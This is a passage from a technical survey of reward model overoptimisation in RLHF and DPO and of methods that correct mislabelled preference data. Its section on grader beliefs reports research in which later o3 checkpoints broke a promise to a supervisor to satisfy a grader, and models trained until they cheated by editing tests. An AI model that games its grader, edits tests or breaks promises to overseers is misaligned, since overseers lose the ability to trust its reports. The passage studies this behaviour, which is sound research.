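Suppose the rewards of the reference model's answers follow the power law, so that one answer in a million scores above 1,000. A policy that writes those answers 1% of the time raises its average reward by about 20, at a KL divergence of 0.08. If it instead wrote answers that score above a million, once in every 100,000 answers, it would get the same increase at a divergence of 0.00015. If the rewards were normally distributed, a divergence of 0.08 could raise the average by at most 0.4 standard deviations.

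Kwa and colleagues prove that, when rewards are heavy-tailed, a policy can reach any chosen average reward while diverging arbitrarily little from the original policy. If true quality is light-tailed, its average hardly changes, because the policy has hardly changed. This part of their argument does not require error and quality to be independent. Such policies exist in these conditions, but training might not find them.

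When quality is light-tailed, a small KL divergence keeps average quality close to its starting point, which limits both the harm and the benefit of training. If the errors are also light-tailed and independent of quality, the KL penalty isn't needed to prevent a decline, because the best policy's expected quality keeps growing as the penalty weakens. Developers can also rule out heavy tails by putting upper and lower limits on the reward, but this can hide real differences between extreme outcomes. For example, if a large loss and a ruinous loss both receive the minimum reward, a trading system won't be trained to avoid the ruinous one more strongly.

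Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores for 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model were roughly normal, but its scores for random strings of tokens were harder to classify. The researchers also searched directly for token sequences with very high rewards. A policy that produced the best sequence they found 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 from the Llama model, and its average reward would rise by less than 0.03.

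Heavy-tailed errors therefore seem unlikely to be a problem for these two models, though no search can cover every possible text. If errors were both light-tailed and independent of quality, optimisation should not make answers worse. Experiments show that it does, and Kwa and colleagues think this is most likely because errors and quality are related. The features that earn undeserved reward may also lower quality, as padding does when a reward model overvalues length.

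### The overoptimisation curves

The best-known of these experiments is in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022). (This is a different Gao from the one who studied label noise.) Tracing how quality changes during optimisation would have taken too many human judgements to be practical, so they replaced people with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project, the gold model. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred. They then trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels, optimised a policy against each proxy, and measured the result with the gold model.

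They measured optimisation by the distance d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the initial one. For best-of-n, the divergence has a simple formula:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

Here log is the natural logarithm. Choosing the best of 16 answers gives a divergence of 1.84 and a distance of 1.35, and choosing the best of 1,000 gives a divergence of 5.91 and a distance of 2.43.

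In both methods, the gold reward first rose and then fell while the proxy reward kept rising. With the initial policy's gold reward set to zero, these curves fitted the results:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The coefficients α and β differ between methods and reward models. Here β is fitted and describes how quickly the gains diminish. It is unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty, which is also written β.

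The peak of each curve is where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so

d* = α / (2β) and R(d*) = α² / (4β)

For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β, so

d* = e^(α/β − 1) and R(d*) = βd*

The coefficients in these examples are invented. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, the best-of-n curve peaks at a gold reward of 1 at a distance of 2, which corresponds to sampling about 147 answers. The gain falls back to zero at a distance of 4. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the reinforcement learning curve peaks at a gold reward of 1.36 at a distance of 2.7, and the gain falls back to zero at a distance of 7.4. Halving β to 0.25 moves the reinforcement learning peak to a distance of 20 and raises it to 5.0, so the best stopping point is very sensitive to the fitted coefficients.

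Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve from results with up to 1,000 answers, and the curve then correctly predicted results with up to 60,000. Their reinforcement learning curve can't be right near the start, because its slope there is infinite.

Larger proxy models gave higher peaks. Their coefficients changed smoothly with size, and for reinforcement learning α stayed about the same while β fell. More data also helped, but the coefficients varied less regularly with the amount of data. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training on four times as much new data brought a large improvement, but going through the same data four times brought none.

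The size of the policy mattered less. A policy with 6 billion parameters started with a higher gold reward than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from training, but both peaked at almost the same distance.

A KL penalty stopped the policy from moving as far from its starting point, much as ending training early would, but it did not improve the gold reward at any given distance. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. They also found that reinforcement learning moves the policy much further than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a safe divergence for one method is a poor guide to what is safe for the other.

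They suggest that two kinds of error affect the curves. Ordinary noise lowers α by making the true gain smaller than the proxy gain from the start, as in the example with 16 answers. The later decline, governed by β, comes mainly from answers unlike those in the training data. For instance, longer answers may always be better within that data, but a policy can make its answers much longer than the length at which this stops being true.

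The experiment contains no labelling errors, because the gold model both supplies the labels and judges the results. The decline therefore comes entirely from the proxy's failure to reproduce the gold model. In practice, errors shared by labellers would add to the decline.

### Later tests of the curves

The 2022 experiments used GPT-3 models, so their coefficients should not be applied to current systems. However, the 2026 survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* still treats the general finding, a widening gap between proxy and true reward, as established.

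Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, filled the main gap in the earlier results, the effect of the amount of data. In their model, the rewards of possible answers are independent normal draws with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of all answers is relevant to any given prompt. They prove that a policy trained on M comparisons, with a KL divergence of at most K, can gain no more than

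σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The expression has two limits because either the permitted divergence or the available information can constrain a policy. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to a prompt. The expected maximum of N normal draws is at most σ√(2 log N). Once the permitted divergence K exceeds the logarithmic term, moving further from the reference model can't raise the limit. The permitted divergence should therefore grow with the logarithm of the amount of data.

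Adding data has sharply diminishing returns under this rule. If the gain is proportional to √(log M), increasing M from 10,000 comparisons to a million raises the gain by only 22%. Random label noise of the kind the Bradley-Terry model assumes changes only the constant of proportionality.

Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. Their largest dataset had 300,000 comparisons, covering 1,000 prompts. The rule explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results and fitted better than the alternatives they tried. It held for best-of-n and for a method that reweights the policy's answers directly. These results are good evidence for the effect of data, but the rule describes how much a policy can gain and does not predict how far quality falls after the peak. The tests also used a gold model in place of people again, so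 they still leave out mistakes that labellers share.

Another line of work tests whether collecting new labels during training delays the decline. Gao and colleagues calculated what should happen if a developer covers the distance d in k equal rounds, training a new reward model for each. If α and β stay the same and distances add up, the final gold reward is

R(d) = d(α − β log d + β log k)

The extra term grows only with the logarithm of k, so going from one round to three helps as much as going from three to nine. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested repeated rounds with a gold model. Overoptimisation shrank from round to round, but the improvement began to level off after three rounds and the problem never disappeared. Restarting each round from the original policy was the most reliable approach, although it left the policy less room to improve.

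### Why low average error is not enough

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) shows why training the reward model until its error is very small may not prevent these problems. Optimisation can turn answers that were rare in the training data into common ones.

Suppose the policy should refuse dangerous requests, and harmful replies in one odd style make up one in 10,000 of the training answers. The paper's example is a harmful reply with every space replaced by a cat emoji. On a scale from 0 to 1, the reward model gives these replies 1 when they deserve 0, and it scores every other answer correctly, so its average error is 0.0001. The policy that maximises this reward still answers every dangerous request harmfully, in that style.

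Fluri and colleagues measure the damage by regret, which is 0 for the best possible policy and 1 for the worst. They call a training distribution safe if every reward model with a low enough average error on it leads to a policy with low regret. When the distribution gives every possible answer some probability, a small enough error guarantees low regret. But the largest error allowed shrinks in proportion to the probability of the rarest answer, which is close to zero for a language model.

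For any fixed error, a data distribution is provably unsafe if it rarely includes the answers that some bad policy would give. If there are enough bad policies with no answers in common, no dataset can cover them all well, so every distribution is unsafe.

They prove a similar result for RLHF with a KL penalty. It applies when the reference model could write any answer and, for every prompt, at least one bad answer is sufficiently unlikely. Suppose the reference model writes a harmful answer a billionth as often as a refusal, so that a million training pairs would almost certainly contain no example of it. If the two answers should score the same but the reward model scores the harmful one 2.2 higher, optimising with β = 0.1 multiplies the harmful answer's odds by about 3.6 billion. Between these two answers, the policy then gives the harmful one 78% of the time. With β = 1, the same error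 would have no visible effect, but an error of 22 would again produce odds of about 3.6 to 1.

Fluri and colleagues raise the main objection to their own results. Their definition counts a distribution as unsafe if even one possible reward model would lead to a bad policy, however unlikely training is to produce it. Neural networks usually do much better than the worst case. The gold-model experiments partly support this objection, since true quality rose for some time before it fell. Fluri and colleagues call their results weak evidence that current methods are not ready for high-stakes use, and a possible explanation for jailbreaks.

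Still, the theorem shows that a test on answers from the training distribution can establish that a reward model is safe to optimise only if it detects errors on extremely rare answers. This is one reason to compare the scores of several reward models, and to lower the reward of answers about which the reward model is uncertain. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) calls lowering these rewards a natural remedy.

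### Overoptimisation in DPO

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found the same rise and fall with DPO, even though it has no separate reward model and never searches for new answers that score well. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, they trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two relatives, IPO and SLiC, which apply different loss functions to the same implicit reward. They tried seven strengths of the KL penalty for each combination of model size and method. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

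As the policy moved further from the reference model, its win rate rose and then fell. With weak penalties, many policies peaked after a quarter of the training data, then got worse. The smallest model overoptimised almost at once, while the largest showed little or no decline with IPO, whose loss is lowest at a fixed margin instead of falling as the margin grows.

The reinforcement learning curve from 2022 also fitted these results, with win rates in place of gold rewards. Its error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the data are stronger evidence that win rates rise and then fall than that they follow this exact formula.

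The explanation lies in what the DPO loss leaves undetermined. Suppose the reference model writes answers A and B equally often, 90% of the labels favour A, and no pair includes a third answer, C, which is gibberish. At β = 1, the loss is lowest when the policy is nine times as likely to write A as B. Both of these policies meet that condition:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First policy | 90% | 10% | 0% |
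| Second policy | 0.9% | 0.1% | 99% |

The loss is identical for both policies because it depends only on the ratio between A and B. Training could therefore end at the second policy, and developers could not tell from the loss. In DPO, the unconstrained scores are part of the policy itself. A reward model's score for C is also unconstrained, but in ordinary RLHF the policy samples new answers during training, which developers can inspect.

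Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO, IPO and SLiC on a small artificial task with a single preference pair. All three methods lowered the probability of the sequences in the pair and moved substantial probability to sequences outside it.

A developer could not have detected the decline from the usual training measurements. For DPO and SLiC, the accuracy of the implicit reward had almost no relation to the win rate. IPO showed a weak relation, but only because larger models did better on both. The training loss was no more informative. Correcting for length changed the results at different KL divergences but did not remove the decline. GPT-4 may have its own biases as a judge. None of the main models had more than 6.9 billion parameters, so the point at which larger models decline remains uncertain.

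### When a model acts on beliefs about its grader

In all the experiments so far, a policy could exploit errors without knowing about the reward model, because training made high-scoring answers more common. A more capable model might learn that its answers are graded and try to work out what the grader rewards. Gao and colleagues did not expect this behaviour from their 2022 models, and they warned that their curves might no longer hold if it appeared.

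In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for reward-seeking in o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. They used four checkpoints, copies of the model saved at successive stages of one reinforcement learning run that aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training.

A model that follows its grader's preferences behaves like one that follows its developer's whenever those preferences match. The researchers therefore changed the models' beliefs so that the preferences conflicted. They fine-tuned one copy of a checkpoint on invented documents, such as news articles and memos, which stated that the grader favoured one coding style and users favoured another. They fine-tuned a second copy on documents that stated the reverse. If the first copy used the style its documents attributed to the grader more than the second copy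 used that same style, the checkpoint was putting the grader's preferences first.

They repeated this with three style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, and with OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law in place of users. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against every alternative, though the increase was clear on some tests and uncertain on others. Their choices changed much less in conflicts that did not involve the grader, so they had not simply become more responsive to any authority in the documents.

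Another experiment tested honesty instead of style. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a file-editing tool, and could then finish its task only by breaking the promise. One set of documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, while the other set said the reverse.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when told the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise when told the grader rewards honesty |
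|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The belief that the grader rewarded honesty changed the late checkpoint's behaviour. The documents did not make it more dishonest, since 87% was close to its rate before fine-tuning. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, showed the same pattern.

The researchers also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks until they cheated by editing the tests. On one measure of coding style, this training raised the average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5.

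The results suggest another way that errors in learned graders could spread. A policy that only repeats what has earned reward must encounter an error before training can reinforce it, but one that acts on its beliefs about the grader could exploit an error it has never encountered, if it correctly predicts that the error exists. Such a policy could also behave well in every test that resembles training and differently elsewhere, so good test results would be weaker evidence about its behaviour in use.

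Højmark and colleagues did not test whether training against a reward model based on human preferences has the same effect, and the question remains open. The grader in their documents checked code automatically, and the experiment involved no labelling errors. The evidence that the tendency grows during training comes from a single run, mostly on short programming tasks, and depends on fine-tuning having changed the intended beliefs and little else.

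## Correcting for wrong labels during training

A developer can try to limit the damage from errors in an existing preference dataset without collecting new labels. The most direct way is to look for labels that seem wrong and change them before training.

### Repairing suspicious labels

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, trained ten reward models on the same HH-RLHF preference pairs in different random orders. They defined a pair's preference strength as the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's, averaged over the ten models. The strength was 9.16 for a pair in which the chosen answer refused to give out a singer's home address and the rejected one supplied it. It was 0.003 for two nearly identical questions about what kind of running a user had in mind. About a quarter of all pairs had a negative strength, which means the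 models scored the rejected answer higher on average, even after training on a label for the other one.

The researchers then had GPT-4 judge pairs from the validation set. It agreed with the original label on 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the highest strength, 54.4% of pairs with strength close to zero, and 16.4% of the 500 pairs with the lowest strength.

Wang and colleagues also sorted the training pairs by strength, divided them into tenths and trained a new reward model on each tenth. Models trained on the weakest 20% of pairs did worse than random guessing, and those trained on the next 20% were right about half the time. Reversing the labels of the weakest 20% made those pairs useful training data.

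The way the pairs were selected explains part of this result. Pairs fall into the weakest 20% because their labels contradict the pattern in the rest of the data, so a model trained only on them learns the reverse of that pattern, whether or not the labels are wrong. The comparison with GPT-4 is better evidence that many of the labels were wrong. But even among the 500 pairs with the lowest strength, reversing every label would have contradicted GPT-4's judgement on about one pair in six.

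This kind of filter can also remove the labels most useful for training a reward model. In the earlier example, only 5% of pairs set a correct but plain answer against a polished but wrong one. If all ten reward models have learned to score only polish, they will contradict the 14% of labels that favour an unpolished answer. About two-thirds of those labels are mistakes. The rest are correct, and they are the only labels that could teach the model to put correctness above polish. Flipping the whole 14% cuts the share of wrong labels from 10% to 5%, but every label then favours the polished answer. Dropping them has the same effect on the labels that remain. Using ten models helps little because all ten learned from the same data.

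Wang and colleagues found that on the tenth of pairs with the greatest preference strength, the training loss fell quickly towards zero while the validation loss rose, apparently because the model was learning surface patterns. Softening the labels on those pairs, so that the model could not reach complete certainty, improved it considerably.

### Changing the loss

Softening a label means training as if it might be wrong. In place of the ordinary loss L(w, l) for a recorded choice of w over l, label smoothing uses

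(1 − ε) · L(w, l) + ε · L(l, w)

When L is the DPO loss, the method is called conservative DPO. It requires one number, ε, and no extra models. At ε = 0.2, the loss on a single labelled pair is lowest at a margin of ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39, so making the model more certain than that does not reduce the loss.

Smoothing limits overconfidence but does not undo the effect of flipped labels. In the running example, careful judges choose A with probability 0.9. A flip rate of 0.2 reduces the share of labels for A to 0.74 and the learned margin from 2.20 to 1.05. Smoothing with ε also set to 0.2 then trains the model as if only 64% of the labels favoured A, which reduces the margin to 0.59.

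Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, changed a sign and added a divisor:

[(1 − ε) · L(w, l) − ε · L(l, w)] / (1 − 2ε)

At ε = 0.2, this is 1.33 times the loss for the recorded label minus 0.33 times the loss for the opposite label. To see why it works, suppose that the correct label favours A, and write L_A and L_B for the ordinary losses on a label for A and a label for B. With probability 1 − ε, the recorded label is correct and the new loss is [(1 − ε)L_A − εL_B] / (1 − 2ε). With probability ε, the label is reversed and L_A and L_B change places. The average is

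[(1 − ε)²L_A − ε(1 − ε)L_B + ε(1 − ε)L_B − ε²L_A] / (1 − 2ε) = L_A

The terms in L_B cancel, and (1 − ε)² − ε² equals 1 − 2ε. With the correction, noisy labels therefore give the same average loss as correct ones. In the running example, the correction raises the best margin from 1.05 back to 2.20.

The correction makes the effect of individual labels more extreme. At a margin of 2.20, the ordinary loss is 0.105 for a label favouring A and 2.303 for a label favouring B. The corrected losses are −0.63 and 3.03. With one label in five reversed, the corrected losses still average 0.105, but the gap between them is two-thirds wider. The correction multiplies the standard deviation of the loss by 1/(1 − 2ε), which becomes severe as the flip rate ε approaches one half.

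| Flip rate | Weight on the recorded label | Weight on the opposite label | Increase in standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.13 | −0.13 | 1.25 times |
| 20% | 1.33 | −0.33 | 1.67 times |
| 30% | 1.75 | −0.75 | 2.5 times |
| 40% | 3.00 | −2.00 | 5 times |

Chowdhury and colleagues prove that, for a simplified policy, an upper limit on its shortfall in reward grows by the same factor. The correction removes the bias from flipped labels but needs more labels to reach the same precision.

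The proof also assumes that the developer knows the flip rate, ε. In practice, Chowdhury and colleagues tune it by cross-validation. Suppose 90% of labels would favour answer A if none were flipped, which corresponds to a margin of 2.20. If the true flip rate is 0.2 and the developer assumes 0.1, the learned margin is 1.39. Overestimating the rate can be worse. At a true rate of 0.1, 82% of labels favour A, and correcting for a rate of 0.2 turns this share into (0.82 − 0.2)/0.6, or 103%. No finite margin fits such a share, so training keeps increasing the margin. The correction also gives the wrong result when people honestly disagree. If 74% of people really prefer A and no labels are wrong, correcting for a flip rate of 0.2 produces a reward model that predicts 90%.

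A large network that memorises individual pairs can keep widening the margin on them even when ε is correct. Most datasets have one label per pair, and the corrected loss on a single label keeps falling as the margin grows. DPO weights each update by the probability that the model gives to the opposite choice. Label smoothing subtracts ε from that weight, while robust DPO adds ε/(1 − 2ε), or 0.33 at ε = 0.2, so it keeps increasing the margin on pairs the model has already learned. The method relies on mislabelled pairs elsewhere in the data to offset these updates.

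Chowdhury and colleagues tested robust DPO on film reviews and on HH-RLHF, using artificially flipped labels. Standard DPO deteriorated at high flip rates, and robust DPO held up better than both standard DPO and label smoothing. They designed the robust DPO loss for random flips at a single rate, which is how the labels were flipped in these tests.

### Treating errors as outliers

Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, avoid the need for a flip rate. They assume that most labels follow the Bradley-Terry model and that a few are outliers, which may be wrong for any reason, including malice. Each pair gets its own offset δ:

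P(w chosen over l) = σ(r(w) − r(l) + δ)

A positive offset accounts for a labeller who chose the answer with the lower reward. Because free offsets could explain away every label, the loss includes a charge of λ|δ| for each pair, which keeps most of them at exactly zero. For a given margin r(w) − r(l), the best offset is

δ = max{ln(1/λ − 1) − margin, 0}

R3M therefore adds almost no computation to training. At λ = 0.5 the logarithm is zero, so any label that contradicts the current rewards gets an offset that cancels the contradiction. If the model has already learned that A is better by 2.20, a label for B has a weight of 0.5 instead of 0.9, so five labels for A balance it, where the ordinary loss would need nine. With 26% of labels favouring B, the learned margin is 1.55, compared with 1.05 under the ordinary loss. But the method cannot distinguish errors from honest minority choices.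 If no labels are flipped and 10% of careful judges choose B, the same setting gives a margin of 2.83, above the true margin of 2.20.

Bukharin and colleagues prove that R3M can learn the true rewards if the number of outliers grows more slowly than the dataset. This condition fails when a constant fraction of labels is wrong, because a dataset 100 times larger then has 100 times as many wrong labels. The guarantee therefore fits a fixed number of deliberate mislabelers better than it fits ordinary human error.

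R3M beat the standard method on all three simulated robots with each of three kinds of artificial labelling error, one of which imitated judges who give too much weight to the end of a clip. With Llama 2 7B trained on dialogue and summaries, and Claude 3 as the judge, R3M also improved on DPO, both with artificially flipped labels and with the original ones. The researchers take the result with the original labels as a sign that the data contain a small share of errors, though the larger margins that R3M produces could also have contributed.

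### Estimating which labellers are reliable

When several people label each pair and the dataset records who gave each label, their agreement is evidence of each person's accuracy. The standard method dates from a 1979 paper by the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene. It starts with a guess at the correct labels, such as the majority vote, and estimates each labeller's accuracy against that guess. It then estimates the correct labels again, giving more weight to the more accurate labellers, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle.

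Weighting labels by each labeller's accuracy can reverse a majority vote. If a labeller who is right 90% of the time chooses A, and two who are each right 60% of the time choose B, the odds in favour of A are (0.9/0.1) × (0.4/0.6)², or 4 to 1.

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, adapted this method to preference training under the name RGPO. For each labeller, they estimate the probability of answering "A", "B" or "tie" given each possible correct verdict, which separates people who often avoid choosing from people who choose wrongly. If the most probable verdict is a tie, they drop the pair from training. They weight the remaining pairs by how far the reliable labellers agree. The weighting is mild, since an evenly split pair would get a weight of 0.5 and a unanimous one 0.88.

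Their experiments used real disagreements rather than artificial noise. On MultiPref, which has 227 labellers, the estimated reliability averaged 0.65, and the share of pairs classed as ties rose from 12% under a simple vote to 29%. The researchers then trained Llama 3 8B with DPO and with parts of their method. On both benchmarks below, a language model compares the trained model's answers with those of a GPT-4 model, and the first benchmark adjusts for answer length.

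| Training on MultiPref | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | Arena-Hard win rate |
|---|---|---|
| DPO with a simple vote | 35.6% | 43.7% |
| Dropping labels given with low confidence | 36.1% | 45.2% |
| Agreement weights only | 35.8% | 42.5% |
| Reliability estimates only | 37.5% | 45.4% |
| Full RGPO | 38.3% | 46.6% |

Most of the improvement came from re-estimating the labels, and little from weighting the pairs. The gains were also uneven. With Qwen2.5 7B and DPO, the AlpacaEval win rate rose by about one point and the Arena-Hard win rate fell by about one.

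Some MultiPref labellers had judged too few pairs for a stable estimate of their reliability. HelpSteer2, the other dataset in the study, does not identify its labellers, so Huang and colleagues treated each position in the list of labels as one person. RGPO still raised most of the win rates, but because different people may have filled the same position, some of those gains could come from dropping ambiguous pairs. *RE-PO*, presented at ICLR 2026, uses a similar alternating procedure to estimate the probability that each label is correct.

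All these procedures assume that each pair has one correct label, so someone with unusual but consistent taste looks unreliable and loses influence. Huang and colleagues describe that label as a statistical summary of conflicting views, not an objectively correct answer, but the person loses the same influence either way.

### Estimating a flip rate for each pair

Most datasets have only one anonymous label per pair, so any estimate of its reliability has to come from the text. Xu and colleagues predict a separate flip rate from the length of the two answers, how predictable the policy finds them, and their implicit rewards. Their loss, FA-DPO, is

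loss = −log[(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)]

where p is the policy's estimate that a careful judge would make the recorded choice. The expression in brackets is the probability of seeing that label once mistakes are included. With the correct ε, this loss has the same minimum as ordinary DPO on correct labels.

At ε = 0.2 and the true margin of 2.20, a label for A has a weight of 0.073 in the gradient and a label for B has a weight of 0.208. Their effects cancel when 74% of labels favour A, which is the share that the flips produce. At ε = 0.5 the weight is zero, so training ignores the pair. Above 0.5 the weight becomes negative, and training favours the answer that the labeller rejected.

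ε is hard to find because it can't be determined from the labels alone. Neural networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorise individual errors, so Xu and colleagues fit the flip-rate model early in training, then alternate between updating it and updating the policy. In one test, accuracy was 97–99% with this early phase and 77–85% without it. Their proof that the estimated flip rates converge to the right values assumes that the policy already predicts the true preferences.

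They tested the loss on UltraFeedback with a small model, Pythia-1B, and compared it with other methods, including *ROPO* (2024), which gives less weight to uncertain pairs. Accuracy in the table is the share of test pairs that the policy's implicit reward orders correctly. The win rate is against the model before preference training.

| Method | Accuracy, no added flips | Accuracy, 20% flipped | Accuracy, 40% flipped | Win rate, no added flips | Win rate, 40% flipped |
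|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 68.2% | 58.6% | 51.9% | 67.0% | 64.4% |
| Conservative DPO | 67.2% | 59.0% | 53.9% | 66.7% | 67.1% |
| Robust DPO | 70.1% | 61.7% | 47.7% | 65.6% | 57.8% |
| *ROPO* | 70.8% | 58.9% | 54.1% | 66.8% | 67.3% |
| FA-DPO | 73.1% | 69.8% | 70.8% | 66.9% | 69.8% |

Robust DPO corrects for flipped labels, but its accuracy fell below random guessing when 40% of labels were flipped, because these flips depended on the pair. FA-DPO lost little accuracy, but the flips were artificial and well suited to it. The researchers assigned each pair a flip probability using a logistic model of the same form as the one in FA-DPO, then reversed every label whose probability exceeded 0.8. Labels on pairs with similar features therefore tended to flip together, which makes the flips easier to recognise. FA-DPO was more accurate with 40% of labels flipped than with 10%, where it scored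 67.2%.

The advantage also appeared in a larger model, Llama 3.1 8B, which reached a win rate of 68.5% with FA-DPO and 56.1% with DPO when 40% of labels were flipped. On the unaltered UltraFeedback labels, the table's only test of naturally occurring errors, FA-DPO was more accurate than DPO but had almost the same win rate, so the evidence that it improves a chat model trained on real labels is weak.

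Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *PORT*, go further and weight individual tokens, the words or word fragments that a language model processes. An answer that gives Sydney as the capital of Australia "as it is the largest city" is wrong, but most of its words don't cause the error, and a label on the whole answer affects every word. In theory, a token should get less weight when the label on its pair is likely to be flipped and when the token has a large effect on the update.

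Because the flip probabilities are unknown, PORT instead ranks all the tokens in a batch by the probability the policy gives them, then compares the ranks of tokens at the same position in the two answers. If a token in the rejected answer ranks far above its counterpart, that may be a sign of a bad label. In tests on HH-RLHF and AlpacaFarm with artificial noise, PORT beat methods that weight whole answers. However, tokens at the same position need not correspond to each other, and a surprising rank may mean that the policy is wrong rather than the label.

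### Comparing labels with those of similar answers

The ratings people gave similar answers also help show whether a label is correct. If an answer got a bad rating but nearly every answer like it got a good one, the bad rating is suspicious. SelectiveRM, the method Pan and colleagues propose in their work on optimal transport, turns this idea into a training objective.

Optimal transport compares two collections of items by matching them so that the total difference between matched items is as small as possible. In SelectiveRM, one collection contains answers with their recorded labels and the other contains answers with the reward model's predictions. The difference is small when two answers have similar content and the label is close to the prediction. Ordinary optimal transport must match every item, including those with wrong labels. SelectiveRM matches only a fraction κ of the data,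 leaves out the items that match worst, and trains on the rest. The best κ in the experiments was roughly one minus the noise rate, so a developer again needs some idea of how many labels are wrong.

Pan and colleagues tested SelectiveRM on three datasets with artificially flipped labels. The labels rated single answers as good or bad instead of comparing two answers. They measured results with R², the share of the variation in the test labels that the predictions explain. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. On HelpSteer, R² rose from 0.087 with ordinary training to 0.308 with SelectiveRM, while the best rival method reached 0.275. On UltraFeedback, SelectiveRM beat the best rival by only 0.461 to 0.456.

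All the methods started from the internal representations of an existing reward model, which had already learned something about human preferences. Starting from a plain language model might have made wrong labels harder to recognise. Pan and colleagues also accept that the method may fail when the noise resembles a genuine pattern. For example, if labellers consistently rate polished answers as good, the method may discard a label that correctly rates a polished but wrong answer as bad.

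### Using a small set of trusted labels

CleanRM, a later method from Pan and colleagues, uses a small set of trusted labels to learn what kinds of mistake people make. It estimates two error rates for each answer: μ, the probability that people rate it bad when it is good, and ν, the probability that they rate it good when it is bad. With good ratings written as 1 and bad ratings as 0, it corrects each recorded rating r to

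(r − ν) / (1 − μ − ν)

Suppose people rate 10% of good answers as bad (μ = 0.1) and 30% of bad answers as good (ν = 0.3). The correction changes a good rating from 1 to about 1.17 and a bad rating from 0 to −0.5. Neither is a possible rating, but the corrected ratings have the right average. If half of a group of answers are truly good, people rate 60% of them good, and the corrected average is 0.6 × 1.17 − 0.4 × 0.5 ≈ 0.5.

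CleanRM estimates the two rates by adjusting them until the corrected ratings resemble the trusted ratings of similar answers, again using optimal transport. It then trains the reward model with a version of the robust DPO formula that has two error rates. The method requires μ + ν to be below 1 for every answer. It can therefore handle a case where people rate bad polished answers good 70% of the time, provided they rate good polished answers bad less than 30% of the time.

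In the main experiment, 5% of the training data kept their original labels and served as the trusted set. The researchers flipped some of the remaining labels, at rates that varied between answers. PKU-SafeRLHF, the third dataset, contains judgements of how harmful answers are. TrainRef is the strongest rival method that also uses trusted labels.

| R² on unaltered test labels | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
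|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
| SelectiveRM | 0.286 | 0.458 | 0.769 |
| TrainRef | 0.291 | 0.470 | 0.771 |
| CleanRM with one error rate for all answers | 0.100 | 0.423 | 0.689 |
| CleanRM | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

Allowing the error rate to vary made a large difference, particularly on HelpSteer. Correcting the loss also mattered, since R² on HelpSteer fell to 0.232 when the researchers kept the varying rates but corrected the predictions instead, as FA-DPO does. Several rivals still had a lower average absolute error than CleanRM.

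The better reward models also produced safer policies. Pan and colleagues used them to train Qwen3-8B and scored its answers on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. The safety score was 0.665 with ordinary reward training, 0.749 with TrainRef and 0.794 with CleanRM.

These experiments make trusted labels look easier to obtain than they are. The trusted set came from the same source as the test labels, so it was correct by definition. A developer who hires experts can't be sure their labels are correct, and MultiPref's two experts disagreed on half of all pairs when ties counted as a separate choice. But a trusted set may not need to be large. On UltraFeedback, the benefit levelled off at about 60% of the trusted set, or 3% of the training data. Pan and colleagues leave the extension to preference pairs for future work.

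### When most labellers make the same mistake

Without trusted labels, all of these methods look for labels that break a pattern, so they fail when the pattern itself is wrong. Suppose seven labellers in ten choose B, the polished but wrong answer. Robust DPO with ε = 0.2 treats this 70% share as 83%, so the learned margin for the correct answer falls further, from −0.85 to −1.61.

Knowing who gave each label may not help correct the errors. If the same seven of ten judges always choose a polished wrong answer over a correct one, and the other three always choose the correct one, the labels alone can't show which group is right. A method that starts from the majority vote will conclude that the seven are right, and will then count a careful judge's vote for the correct answer as evidence for the wrong one.

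A more elaborate model of the errors cannot solve this, because different facts can produce the same labels. If careful judges choose A 90% of the time and 75% of labels are reversed, 30% of the labels favour A. The same 30% would result if 70% of people preferred B and nobody made a mistake. Any method that uses only the labels must give the same result in both cases, so it is wrong in at least one.

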